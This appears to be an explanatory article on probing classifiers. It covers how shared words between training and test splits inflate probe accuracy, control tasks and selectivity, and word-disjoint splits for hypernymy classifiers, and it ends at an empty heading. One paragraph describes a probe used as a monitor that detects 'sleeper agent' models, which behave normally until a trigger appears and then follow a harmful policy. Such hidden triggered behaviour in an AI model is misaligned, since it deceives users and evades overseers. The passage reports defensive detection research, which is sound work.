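# Harder held-out splits for probing experiments: how word overlap inflates probe accuracy

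## What a probe measures and how shared words can raise its score

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether they encode some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. Researchers score the probe on examples it was not trained on, usually chosen at random. In ordinary text, a random split leaves most of the same words in both the training and the test data. The probe can then score well by memorizing which label went with which word, and researchers may mistake that score for evidence that the network encodes the property. Harder splits keep chosen words, names, authors or whole datasets out of the training data so that memorizing them no longer helps.

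### The probing experiment

Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher freezes a trained language model, meaning its weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. The model processes sentences in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a vector for every word. This vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the word's representation at that layer. The researcher picks a layer, collects its vectors and pairs each with a label from a human annotator, such as noun or verb. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the pairs and holds out the rest. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out vectors it labels correctly.

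In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov writes the network as f, its representation of an input x at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The probe's score depends on f, the data used to train f, g, and the data used to train and test g. Researchers usually want to learn about f, but the score doesn't separate the effect of f from the effects of the other three.

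The simplest g is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives it as ŷ = softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each label. A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with at least one hidden layer. It can draw curved boundaries and can also store more arbitrary facts about individual words.

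The procedure is much the same for large language models. In a 2024 experiment summarised in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through a model, collected vectors from its intermediate layers and trained a linear classifier to predict which statements were true. The classifier separated true statements from false ones well on vectors from the early to middle part of the network, and less well on vectors from later layers.

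Researchers infer from a high score that the network encodes the property. Their hypothesis is usually that the network developed some notion of the property during its own training and encodes it to do its own task better. Nobody can test this directly. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an introduction to the method, proposes testing instead that a probe from a particular family of functions, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use features of the representation to predict the property on held-out examples better than it could from a baseline representation. The split determines which examples are held out, and a held-out example can be new to the probe even if nearly everything in it also appeared in its training data.

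### Reading the property or recalling the word

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020), from Charles University in Prague, distinguishes two ways for a probe to succeed. A probe that generalises extracts something from the vector that corresponds to the label, and would do so equally well for a word that was not in its training data. A probe that memorises identifies the word from its vector and outputs the label that word had in training. A researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these happened.

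Stanford NLP illustrates the danger with a toy language whose words belong to the classes Q, R and S. A toy network marks each word with one of only two symbols, which do not separate R from S. A probe that sees only the symbols will confuse R and S, and its errors correctly show that the network lacks the distinction. But real vectors carry many kinds of information, probably including the word's identity. A probe that also sees the word's identity can learn that one word is an R and another an S. It then gets both right, and the results no longer show that the network lacks the distinction.

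Older static embeddings assign one fixed vector to each word, so the vector identifies the word and a probe can easily memorise which label goes with it. Modern networks produce contextual vectors, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. This makes memorisation harder, but the word is still easy to identify from its vector.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the vectors in BERT, a language model, still identify their input tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a linear map from each token's vector at a given layer back to its input vector, then checked whether the nearest input vector in the same sentence belonged to the right token. At the last layer this recovered 93% of tokens, even though, by a gradient-based estimate, the median contribution of the original input to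 its own last-layer vector was only 10.7%, with the rest coming from context. So heavy mixing with context does not erase identity. The test was fairly easy, since the map only had to pick out the right token from a few dozen in the sentence.

Later work tested newer models on harder versions of the task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT up to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for a word's lexeme, the dictionary word behind its inflected forms. In English, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers and became less accurate with depth. In Turkish, average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Frequent words were the easiest to identify, and they are also the ones that appear in both the training and test sets of a random split. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language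 Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token from a model's entire vocabulary. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

A probe can therefore memorise more easily on some layers than on others. If a probe for part of speech scores higher on an early layer than on a later one, the early layer may represent part of speech better, or it may just make words easier to recognise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raised this doubt about comparisons between the layers of ELMo, a predecessor of BERT.

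### The arithmetic of seen and unseen words

A word type is a distinct word form, and a token, from here on, is one occurrence of it in text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type also occurred in the probe's training data. Let A_seen be the probe's accuracy on those tokens and A_unseen its accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

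A = s·A_seen + (1 − s)·A_unseen

This average can hide the difference between a probe that has memorized words and one that has learned a grammatical rule. Suppose s = 0.9 and the probe is a lookup table that stores the most common label of each word in its training data and has no other information about grammar. It labels seen words correctly 98% of the time, missing only some words that can take several labels, such as "run". It labels every unseen word "noun", which is correct 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40 = 92.2%. A probe that had learned a real rule and scored 92.2% on both seen and unseen words would have the same overall accuracy.

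The formula also shows that overall accuracy tells us little about accuracy on unseen words. If A = 92.2% and s = 0.9, accuracy on unseen words could be anywhere from 22% (if the probe is perfect on seen words) to 100% (if it scores about 91.3% on seen words). Raising the lookup table's accuracy on unseen words to 90% would make it much more general but increase its overall score by only five points.

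Hewitt and Liang give each word type a random label in their control tasks, so a probe can only memorize the labels of words it sees in training. They derive the best possible accuracy as s, the fraction of test tokens whose word types appear in training, plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. If s is 0.9 and the chance of guessing correctly is 5%, a probe can reach 90.5% through word overlap alone, on a task with no linguistic content.

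One remedy is a word-disjoint split, in which no target word occurs in both training and test, so s is zero. This is simple with static embeddings, because the researcher can divide the vocabulary in two. It is harder with contextual vectors, which come from whole sentences, because any two sizeable sets of sentences share many words, as the Prague researchers point out. Scoring the probe only on test words that are absent from training does not fully solve the problem, because such words are mostly rare, and a probe may fail on them for that reason. The raw difference between A_seen and A_unseen on an ordinary test set is therefore a poor measure of memorisation, so the Prague group built matched sets of seen and unseen words instead.

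### What else the two sides can share

Words are only one of the things that a random split can leave on both sides. The examples in this table are invented.

| Shared unit | In training | In test | What the probe can store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole example | "The film was dull." (negative) | The same sentence, from a duplicate entry | The sentence's label |
| Word type | "an old house" (noun) | "the house on the hill" | "house" is a noun |
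| Lemma | "She walked home" (verb) | "They walk to school" | Forms of "walk" are verbs |
| Name | A question about Marie Curie that the model answered correctly | Another question about Marie Curie | The model is right about Curie |
| Sentence template | "Everyone knows that iron is a metal" (true) | "Everyone knows that ice floats" | "Everyone knows that" goes with true |
| Author | A harsh critic's review of one play (negative) | The same critic on another play | This style goes with negative |
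| Topic | An abusive post about football | A different post about football | Football goes with abuse |
| Statement pair | "Paris is in France" (true) | "Paris is in Spain" | Sentences like this one are true |

The formula carries over if "seen" means that the unit occurred in training. For the overlap to raise a score, though, the probe must be able to identify the unit from the vector, and the unit must predict the label. Part of speech easily meets the second condition, since most words nearly always take the same tag. A name meets it only if the label varies with the person, for instance because a model answers questions about some people more accurately than about others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers by language models, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A random split put questions about the same scientist in both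 the training and test sets, and the paper warns that a probe can then exploit regularities of the person and miss any general signal of correctness. Its main results use a grouped split, which keeps all the questions about a person together.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the stored label is wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a real case. Each example in its data has two nearly identical versions, one with a conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory and one without. Under a random split by row, a test item often had its near-copy in training with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. When both versions were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56. A leaky split can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and a researcher who used those scores to choose a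 layer could choose badly.

Overlap does not always raise a probe's score by much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences from artificial random processes and probed for the belief state, meaning the probabilities an ideal observer would give to the hidden state of the process at each point. Neighbouring positions have similar belief states, so a random split places test positions between almost identical training positions. When the probes were tested on entirely separate sequences instead, the median R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.986 to 0.976 across 240 combinations of model and process. The main exception was one family of processes, where in one setting the score dropped from 0.88 to 0.74 on separate sequences, and to 0.64 when the split followed contiguous stretches of a single sequence. There is no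 good way to know how much overlap has raised a particular score without running the stricter split.

### Recoverable, general, used

Reports of probing results often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that information about the property can be recovered from the representation, that the probe found a general rule for recovering it, and that the network itself uses the information.

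Recoverability, taken literally, is a very weak requirement. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. Exceptions exist only for parameter settings that ordinary initialisation and training reach with probability zero, and billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. So anything that can be worked out from the prompt can, in principle, be worked out from that vector. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Stanford NLP compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a classifier can work from its photographs.

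A simple probe gives evidence about how easily information can be extracted from vectors, as well as whether it is there. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of reconstructing text from a model's vectors, makes the same distinction. The vectors for a sequence fit exactly one text, and the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently. A high score from a linear probe shows that a very simple function can produce the labels. A low score is weaker evidence because the probe may not be expressive enough, as Barez and colleagues note.

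Splits mainly help test the claim that the probe found a general rule. The lookup table in the invented example shows that word identity is easy to read from the vectors, but it has no rule for part of speech, and a word-disjoint split would cut its score to about 40%. Passing this harder test doesn't show what the rule is, because a split can only rule out dependence on the units it separates, which here are words. For example, a probe that labels every word ending in "-ly" an adverb will do fairly well on new words even if the network doesn't represent adverbs as a category.

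No split can show that the network uses the information, because that requires intervening on the network. One method, amnesic probing, removes from a vector h the component along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Another copies the component from one input to another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Results so far are mixed. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues in which using a probe to adjust a language model's vectors improved its handling of subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model relied on. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read very accurately and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. Even that does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold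 a second copy elsewhere.

*Understanding Large Language Models* concludes from the success of truth probes that the model is itself "determining the truth of a statement" in its early and middle layers. The probe's accuracy supports a weaker claim, that a statement's truth can be recovered from the model's activations. How far it supports a general rule depends on what the training and test statements had in common. Showing that the model determines truth and acts on it would require an intervention.

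A probe can serve as a monitor whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe found. Barez and colleagues discuss a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a harmful policy. The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but it still separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A monitor has to work on prompts unlike those in its training data, so it matters most that the probe has learned a general rule.

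## Random labels and untrained networks as tests of the probe

To see how much a probe can do on its own, some researchers keep the real labels but replace the trained network with an untrained one that has random weights. Others keep the trained network and randomize the labels. Probes do surprisingly well in both cases.

### Probes on untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) tests which training task teaches a network the most about grammar. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, and compared them with LSTMs that had random weights. Their probes were multilayer perceptrons with 1,000 hidden units. For each word of Wall Street Journal text, a probe predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags, which describe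 how a word combines syntactically with its neighbours.

The table compares their language model trained on 63 million sentences with the better of two untrained networks, using the best LSTM layer of each. The last column shows the results for a lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Trained network | Untrained network | Lookup table |
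|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network is only three points behind on part of speech. Its 93.8% accuracy could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned grammar. With 1% of the data, the gap grows to 20 points and the untrained network falls below the lookup table.

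Zhang and Bowman explain this by memorisation. Random weights still mix each word with its neighbours, so different combinations of words produce different vectors. With enough training examples, a probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations. This doesn't help when training examples are few, because most combinations in the test data are then new to the probe.

This is even clearer in the layer below the LSTM, where each word of the untrained network has a fixed random vector with no information about context or grammar. A probe trained on all the data scored about 90% on these vectors by learning a tag for each word, almost exactly matching the lookup table. Trained word vectors did no better at this layer until the researchers reduced the probe's training data.

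To check their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict, from the vector at one position, the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Trained networks therefore made neighbouring words harder to identify but tags easier to predict, which is good evidence that their advantage in tagging comes from something other than word identity. This result doesn't show how much of the trained network's 96.9% came from memorised words. Scoring seen and unseen words separately would have been a more direct test, but Zhang and Bowman did not do this.

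### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise from a trained network's vectors. An untrained network provides a baseline score but does not show this.

For part of speech, they draw one label C(v) at random for each word type v and give it to every token of that type. If "run" gets the label "determiner", then every "run" in the training and test data is labeled a determiner, whatever its role in the sentence. They draw from the real distribution of tags, so common tags stay roughly as common as before. Because the labels are arbitrary, the network cannot have learned them during its training.

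They built another control for dependency edges, a task in which the probe must identify each word's grammatical parent. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed position would not work as a label. They instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, the first word or the last word.

The measure they derive from this is selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

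Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, which is hand-annotated newspaper text. The multilayer probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of vectors, instead of a linear one.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
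|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. The extra capacity helps the probe memorise words but barely helps it find tags. Linear probes can memorise too, since the linear probe still gets 71.2% of the random labels right.

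Choosing a probe is harder for dependency edges. The multilayer probes are three to five points more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear function may be unable to capture some information about syntax. But one of the multilayer probes is more accurate on random rules than on real grammar. Selectivity for dependency edges also can't be compared directly with selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, because a probe has to recall one of only three rules per word in the dependency control and one of 45 tags in the tagging control.

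### Making probes more selective

Researchers usually regularise a probe with dropout, which switches off random parts of its input and hidden layers during training. Dropout slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer part-of-speech probes, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. This makes sense if such methods usually aim to close the gap between training and test accuracy. When the same words appear in both sets, a memorised label is correct in both, so memorising it does not create a gap.

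Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The probe with one hidden layer still scored 97.2% on part of speech, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Penalising large weights also worked at the right setting, though Hewitt and Liang found no setting that was obviously right in advance. Cutting the number of training sentences raised selectivity on part of speech, in line with Zhang and Bowman's results, but it lowered accuracy on dependency edges too much.

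The two kinds of probe also made different errors. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". It was worse at singular proper nouns that end in -s, and often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. After reading the errors by hand, Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, some of the distinctions in its output come from the probe and not from ELMo.

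### Comparing layers again

Several earlier studies found that probes for part of speech score higher on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But control accuracy was also higher on the first layer, at 71.2% against about 65%, so selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. If words are easier to recognise on the first layer, that alone could explain its 0.6-point lead in part-of-speech accuracy.

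A part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on ELMo's word vectors after they had passed through an untrained LSTM with random weights, and 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer. These accuracies give no sign that training taught the layer anything about part of speech. Selectivity, however, was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer must rely on properties that emerged in training, since those probes have less access to word identity.

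"Must" is too strong, because the same probe could still learn about 88% of the random labels from the trained layer, which leaves plenty of room for memorisation. Their paper also describes the second layer as more selective for every probe, but in its own figures the bilinear probe for dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Stanford NLP's introduction is more careful about the layer comparison, saying that the result "merely reopens the question".

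### Lemmas and inflections in newer models

Li and Subramani applied the same control to their 25 models. The real labels were each word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection, which in English was one of eight categories such as plural or past.

In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe identified 97.4% of inflections and 49.2% of the corresponding random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 48 points. For lemmas, the figures were 79.6% and 65.0%, a selectivity of 15 points. Other models gave similar results in English. Beyond the earliest layers, selectivity was mostly between 40 and 60 points for inflection and between 5 and 18 for lemmas. Li and Subramani describe the lemma figures as close to zero and conclude that the high lemma accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations.

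Much of this difference comes from the tasks themselves. Thousands of word forms share the category "plural", so a probe can do well by finding what plural words have in common. But a lemma covers only a few forms, so predicting it mostly requires memorising the label for each form, as the control task does. The real task is easier than the control only where several forms share a lemma and their vectors reflect that.

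If this is right, lemma selectivity should be higher in languages with more forms per lemma. The next table shows the average number of forms per lemma in each of Li and Subramani's datasets, alongside the linear probe's selectivity in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested in all six languages.

| Language | Forms per lemma | Lemma selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | −0.1 |
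| German | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Five of the six languages fit this pattern. In Chinese, nearly every lemma has a single form, so the real task and the control are practically the same, and we can't infer anything about the model from a selectivity of zero. Turkish doesn't fit at all. Its dataset is the smallest, with about 21,000 words, and a multilayer probe on the same layer reaches a selectivity of 12.8, so the linear result may be due more to the probe and the data than to the language. Li and Subramani also warn that lemma prediction has far more classes, and that this added difficulty could explain part of the gap between the two tasks.

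Their figures also show why selectivity is a poor way to rank layers. In Llama's first layer, the linear probe scored 91.2% on inflection and 87.1% on the control, so selectivity was only 4 points. It rose to 48 points by the middle layer, mostly because control accuracy fell. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, accuracy on inflection fell from 98.2% a quarter of the way through the network to 95.5% at the end. Selectivity still rose from 47 to 68 points, because the words had become much harder to recognise.

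Word identity also becomes harder to decode as a model trains. Li and Subramani probed saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B and found that lemmas were easier to decode early in training than late, while inflection was easy to decode almost from the start. Consistent with this, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs preserved neighbouring words better than any trained network they tested.

### What a probe could memorise and what it did

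Random labels per word type are still in use. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reruns its probes with them to check for memorisation. The probes take as input the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each of a model's vectors into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The paper argues that a probe relying only on word identity would fit the random labels as well as the real ones.

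That holds for a probe with room to store every word. A smaller probe may fit the real labels better than random ones even if it uses only facts about individual words. Words with the same tag tend to have similar vectors, so the probe can store one label for a whole cluster. Random labels vary within each cluster, which makes them about the hardest labels to memorise. A large selectivity therefore shows that the arrangement of the vectors suits the real labels, but some of the probe's accuracy may still come from memorisation.

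Low selectivity is just as ambiguous. Suppose two multilayer probes both score 97.3% on part-of-speech tagging and 92.8% on the control task, giving each a selectivity of 4.5. One has memorised a tag for every common word, while the other has learned a pattern that separates nouns from verbs and would also work on words outside its training data. The control task measures the probes' capacity to memorise, but neither score shows whether a probe relied on memorisation to tag parts of speech.

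Some researchers reject the preference for selective probes altogether. Belinkov reviews an argument by Pimentel and colleagues (2020) that a probe's job is to estimate how much information the vectors carry about a property. A weak probe underestimates it, so researchers should use the most complex probe they can. In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues apply a control function c to the vectors h and measure how much information about the property z is lost:

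G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Here I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) later found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity in theory and in experiments, so the choice between them matters less than the dispute suggests. Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure the length of the shortest code that transmits the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

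Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of sentences. Whole sentences seldom repeat, so if each had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new sentences, and every probe would look selective. A researcher who probes for truth would first have to guess what the probe might be memorising, such as names or topics that recur across sentences, and then assign the random labels to those.

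Random labels also change the distribution of the data, even for words. In real text, a word's tag is related to its ending, frequency and place in the sentence, and some words change tags with context. In the control task, each word has the same label everywhere, and only the word's identity predicts it. Hewitt and Liang's sampling keeps the tags about as common as before but removes these relationships. The probe therefore solves a different problem, and how much it memorises there may be a poor guide to how much it memorises on real tags. The matched sets of seen and unseen words in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* avoid this difficulty because they need no random labels.

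## Word-disjoint splits for relations between words

Word-disjoint splits keep test words out of the training data and don't require random labels. Researchers adopted them in the mid-2010s for classifiers of word pairs, because those classifiers could classify most pairs correctly using only one word of each pair.

### Judging one word and ignoring the other

Hypernymy is the "is a kind of" relation. "Animal" is a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". To build a hypernymy classifier, researchers take the vectors of two words, join them end to end or subtract one from the other, and train on pairs marked true or false. If the training data contain the true pairs (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), the classifier can learn that a pair is usually true when its second word is "animal". It will then correctly accept (horse, animal) but also wrongly accept (banana,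 animal).

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, named this lexical memorisation, where the classifier learns that a specific word in a specific slot strongly indicates the label. They trained classifiers on static embeddings built from Wikipedia, using five existing datasets of 1,692 to 14,547 word pairs each. Two, BLESS and Baroni 2012, cover hypernyms. The others also include looser relations, such as the one between a chair and its legs.

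Under a random split, Levy and colleagues gave one classifier only an arbitrary code for the second word, so it could do nothing but memorise. They gave another the word vectors as well. They then switched to word-disjoint splits and compared the best classifier overall with the best one that received only the second word's vector. They also tried accepting any pair whose vectors were similar enough. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) with recall (the share of true pairs that are accepted). The last column gives the F1 of accepting every pair, calculated from the share of true pairs in each full dataset.

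| Dataset | Random: second word's code | Random: code and vectors | Word-disjoint: best classifier | Word-disjoint: second word only | Word-disjoint: similarity | Accept every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
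| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

On BLESS, a classifier given only the code for the second word scored 0.960, and adding the vectors did not improve on that. The word-disjoint split cut the score to 0.665. Scores on the other four datasets fell by about five points at most, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers had different inputs under the two splits. Memorisation helps on BLESS because 1,185 of its hypernym pairs share only 129 second words, as Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg point out in *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016). It helps less on Baroni 2012, where the false pairs are reshuffled true ones and so contain the same words. The results on Kotlerman 2010 and Turney 2014 are weak evidence either way, since the best classifier under the word-disjoint split did no better than accepting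 every pair.

Even with new test words, classifiers given only the second word of each pair scored nearly as high on BLESS as those given both words, and just as high on Levy 2014. Labels memorised from training can't explain this. Levy and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learn to recognise "prototypical hypernyms", words that name categories. Such words appear in contexts like "animals such as" or "other animals", and their vectors reflect this, so a classifier can recognise a category word that was not in its training data.

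To test the idea, they paired the first words of true test pairs with the second words of other true test pairs, which gave mostly false combinations like (banana, animal). A classifier that judged the relation between the words would reject these. But across all datasets and classifiers, the acceptance rate for mismatched pairs was about 0.935 times the rate for true pairs, so a classifier that accepts 80% of true pairs would also accept about 75% of mismatched ones.

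A linear classifier can hardly do otherwise. It gives each pair a score s(x, y) = a·x + b·y + c, where a and b are learned vectors and c is a learned number. One part of the score depends only on the first word and another only on the second, so swapping the second words of two pairs leaves the total unchanged:

s(dog, animal) + s(rifle, weapon) = s(dog, weapon) + s(rifle, animal)

Suppose the classifier accepts pairs with positive scores. If it accepts both true pairs on the left, the total is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. Subtracting the vectors instead of joining them gives a score of the same form. Levy and colleagues tried two classifiers that take the similarity of x and y into account, and the ratio fell from 0.935 to 0.618. The better one raised F1 by nine points on Baroni 2012 but changed it by at most four points on the other datasets.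 They suspect that vectors built from the contexts of single words may not contain the relation at all.

### Dividing a graph of words

A word-disjoint split for pairs can be built from a graph in which each word is a node and each pair, true or false, is an edge. The nodes are divided into a training group and a test group. Pairs with both words in the training group become training data, and pairs with both in the test group become test data. Pairs with one word in each group must be discarded.

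A word-disjoint split discards many pairs. If a share p of the words goes to training at random, about p² of the pairs end up in the training data and (1 − p)² in the test data. An even division loses half the pairs, as happened to Levy and colleagues. With p = 0.8 the loss drops to 32%, but only 4% of the pairs are left for testing.

A researcher can keep some of these pairs by choosing a division that few edges cross. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025), a study of fine-tuning language models, uses the Kernighan–Lin algorithm for this, which swaps nodes between two groups to reduce the number of crossing edges. Its data has only 44 distinct hypernyms, so each connects to many hyponyms and some crossing edges are hard to avoid.

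Two other projects published both kinds of split for the same data. For *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate 2,616 word pairs on how far the first word is a type of the second. For *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) collected 70,679 pairs from the lexical database WordNet and three other knowledge bases.

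| Data | Random split: training / validation / test | Word-disjoint split: training / validation / test | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | 1,831 / 130 / 655 | 1,133 / 85 / 269 | 43% |
| Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan | 49,475 / 3,534 / 17,670 | 20,335 / 1,350 / 6,610 | 60% |
| RankAlign | 3,000 / – / 1,000 | 2,676 / – / 419 | 23% |

The validation set, which researchers use to choose a classifier's settings, needs its own words too. Levy and colleagues took their validation set from the training data. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that this tends to select settings that favour memorisation and do badly on the test set.

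*Instantiation* (2018), a study of pairs such as (George Washington, President of the United States), divides the test data into many small folds instead of using a single split. For each fold, it removes every training and validation pair that shares a member with any pair in the fold. Small folds remove fewer training pairs, but each one requires training a new classifier.

Vulić and colleagues recommend keeping both splits, partly because two splits give more ways to distinguish between models. They accept that training on a word-disjoint split may produce a more general model that better handles pairs of unfamiliar words. But they repeat an argument from Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan that a random split is closer to ordinary use. In practice, a system has usually seen both words of a new pair separately, and it helps to know that "animal" is often a hypernym.

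That knowledge can also mislead. On HyperLex's scale from 0 to 10, people rated (mammal, animal) 10 and (plant, animal) 0.13, while two regression models gave both pairs about 7. And the argument is about building useful systems. How often "animal" was right in training is irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know whether the vectors encode hypernymy.

### Reading the drop in score

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan found that the F1 of their best embedding classifier fell from 0.746 under the random split to 0.637 under the word-disjoint one. The word-disjoint test set was probably just harder, because the F1 of SLQS fell further, from 0.589 to 0.464, and SLQS can't memorise words. It is a formula that compares how general two words are, and it uses labelled data only to tune its settings. The classifiers also had less than half as much training data under the word-disjoint split, so their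 drop may not be due to memorisation.

HyperLex has a similar problem. Verbs make up 17% of its random test set and 26% of its word-disjoint one, and some models handle verbs much better or worse than nouns.

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg think small training sets explain much of the drop that Levy and colleagues saw. They made a word-disjoint split that discarded only about 30% of the pairs and put roughly 90% of the rest into training, and scores did not fall dramatically. They suggest that the classifiers had learned which regions of the vector space contain category words. A word-disjoint split can still put near-synonyms on opposite sides. In BLESS, for example, "device" was in the training data and "appliance", which has a similar vector, was in the test data.

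The good scores also did not mean that the classifiers had learned the relation. When Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg added 139 mismatched pairs such as (rifle, animal) to the ordinary BLESS test data, the best classifier labelled 121 of them as true pairs. Its average precision, which is high when true pairs rank above false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an unsupervised similarity measure rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

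Better training data or richer inputs can help classifiers under word-disjoint splits. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015), a classifier under such a split quickly lost precision as random word pairs were added to the test data. With five times as many random pairs as original ones, a classifier also trained on negative examples had the higher F-score. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) gave its models dictionary definitions of both words. Most of their scores differed by no more than 2 to 3% between the two splits, while a classifier with only word2vec embeddings lost 11.5%.

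### Does BERT know hypernyms?

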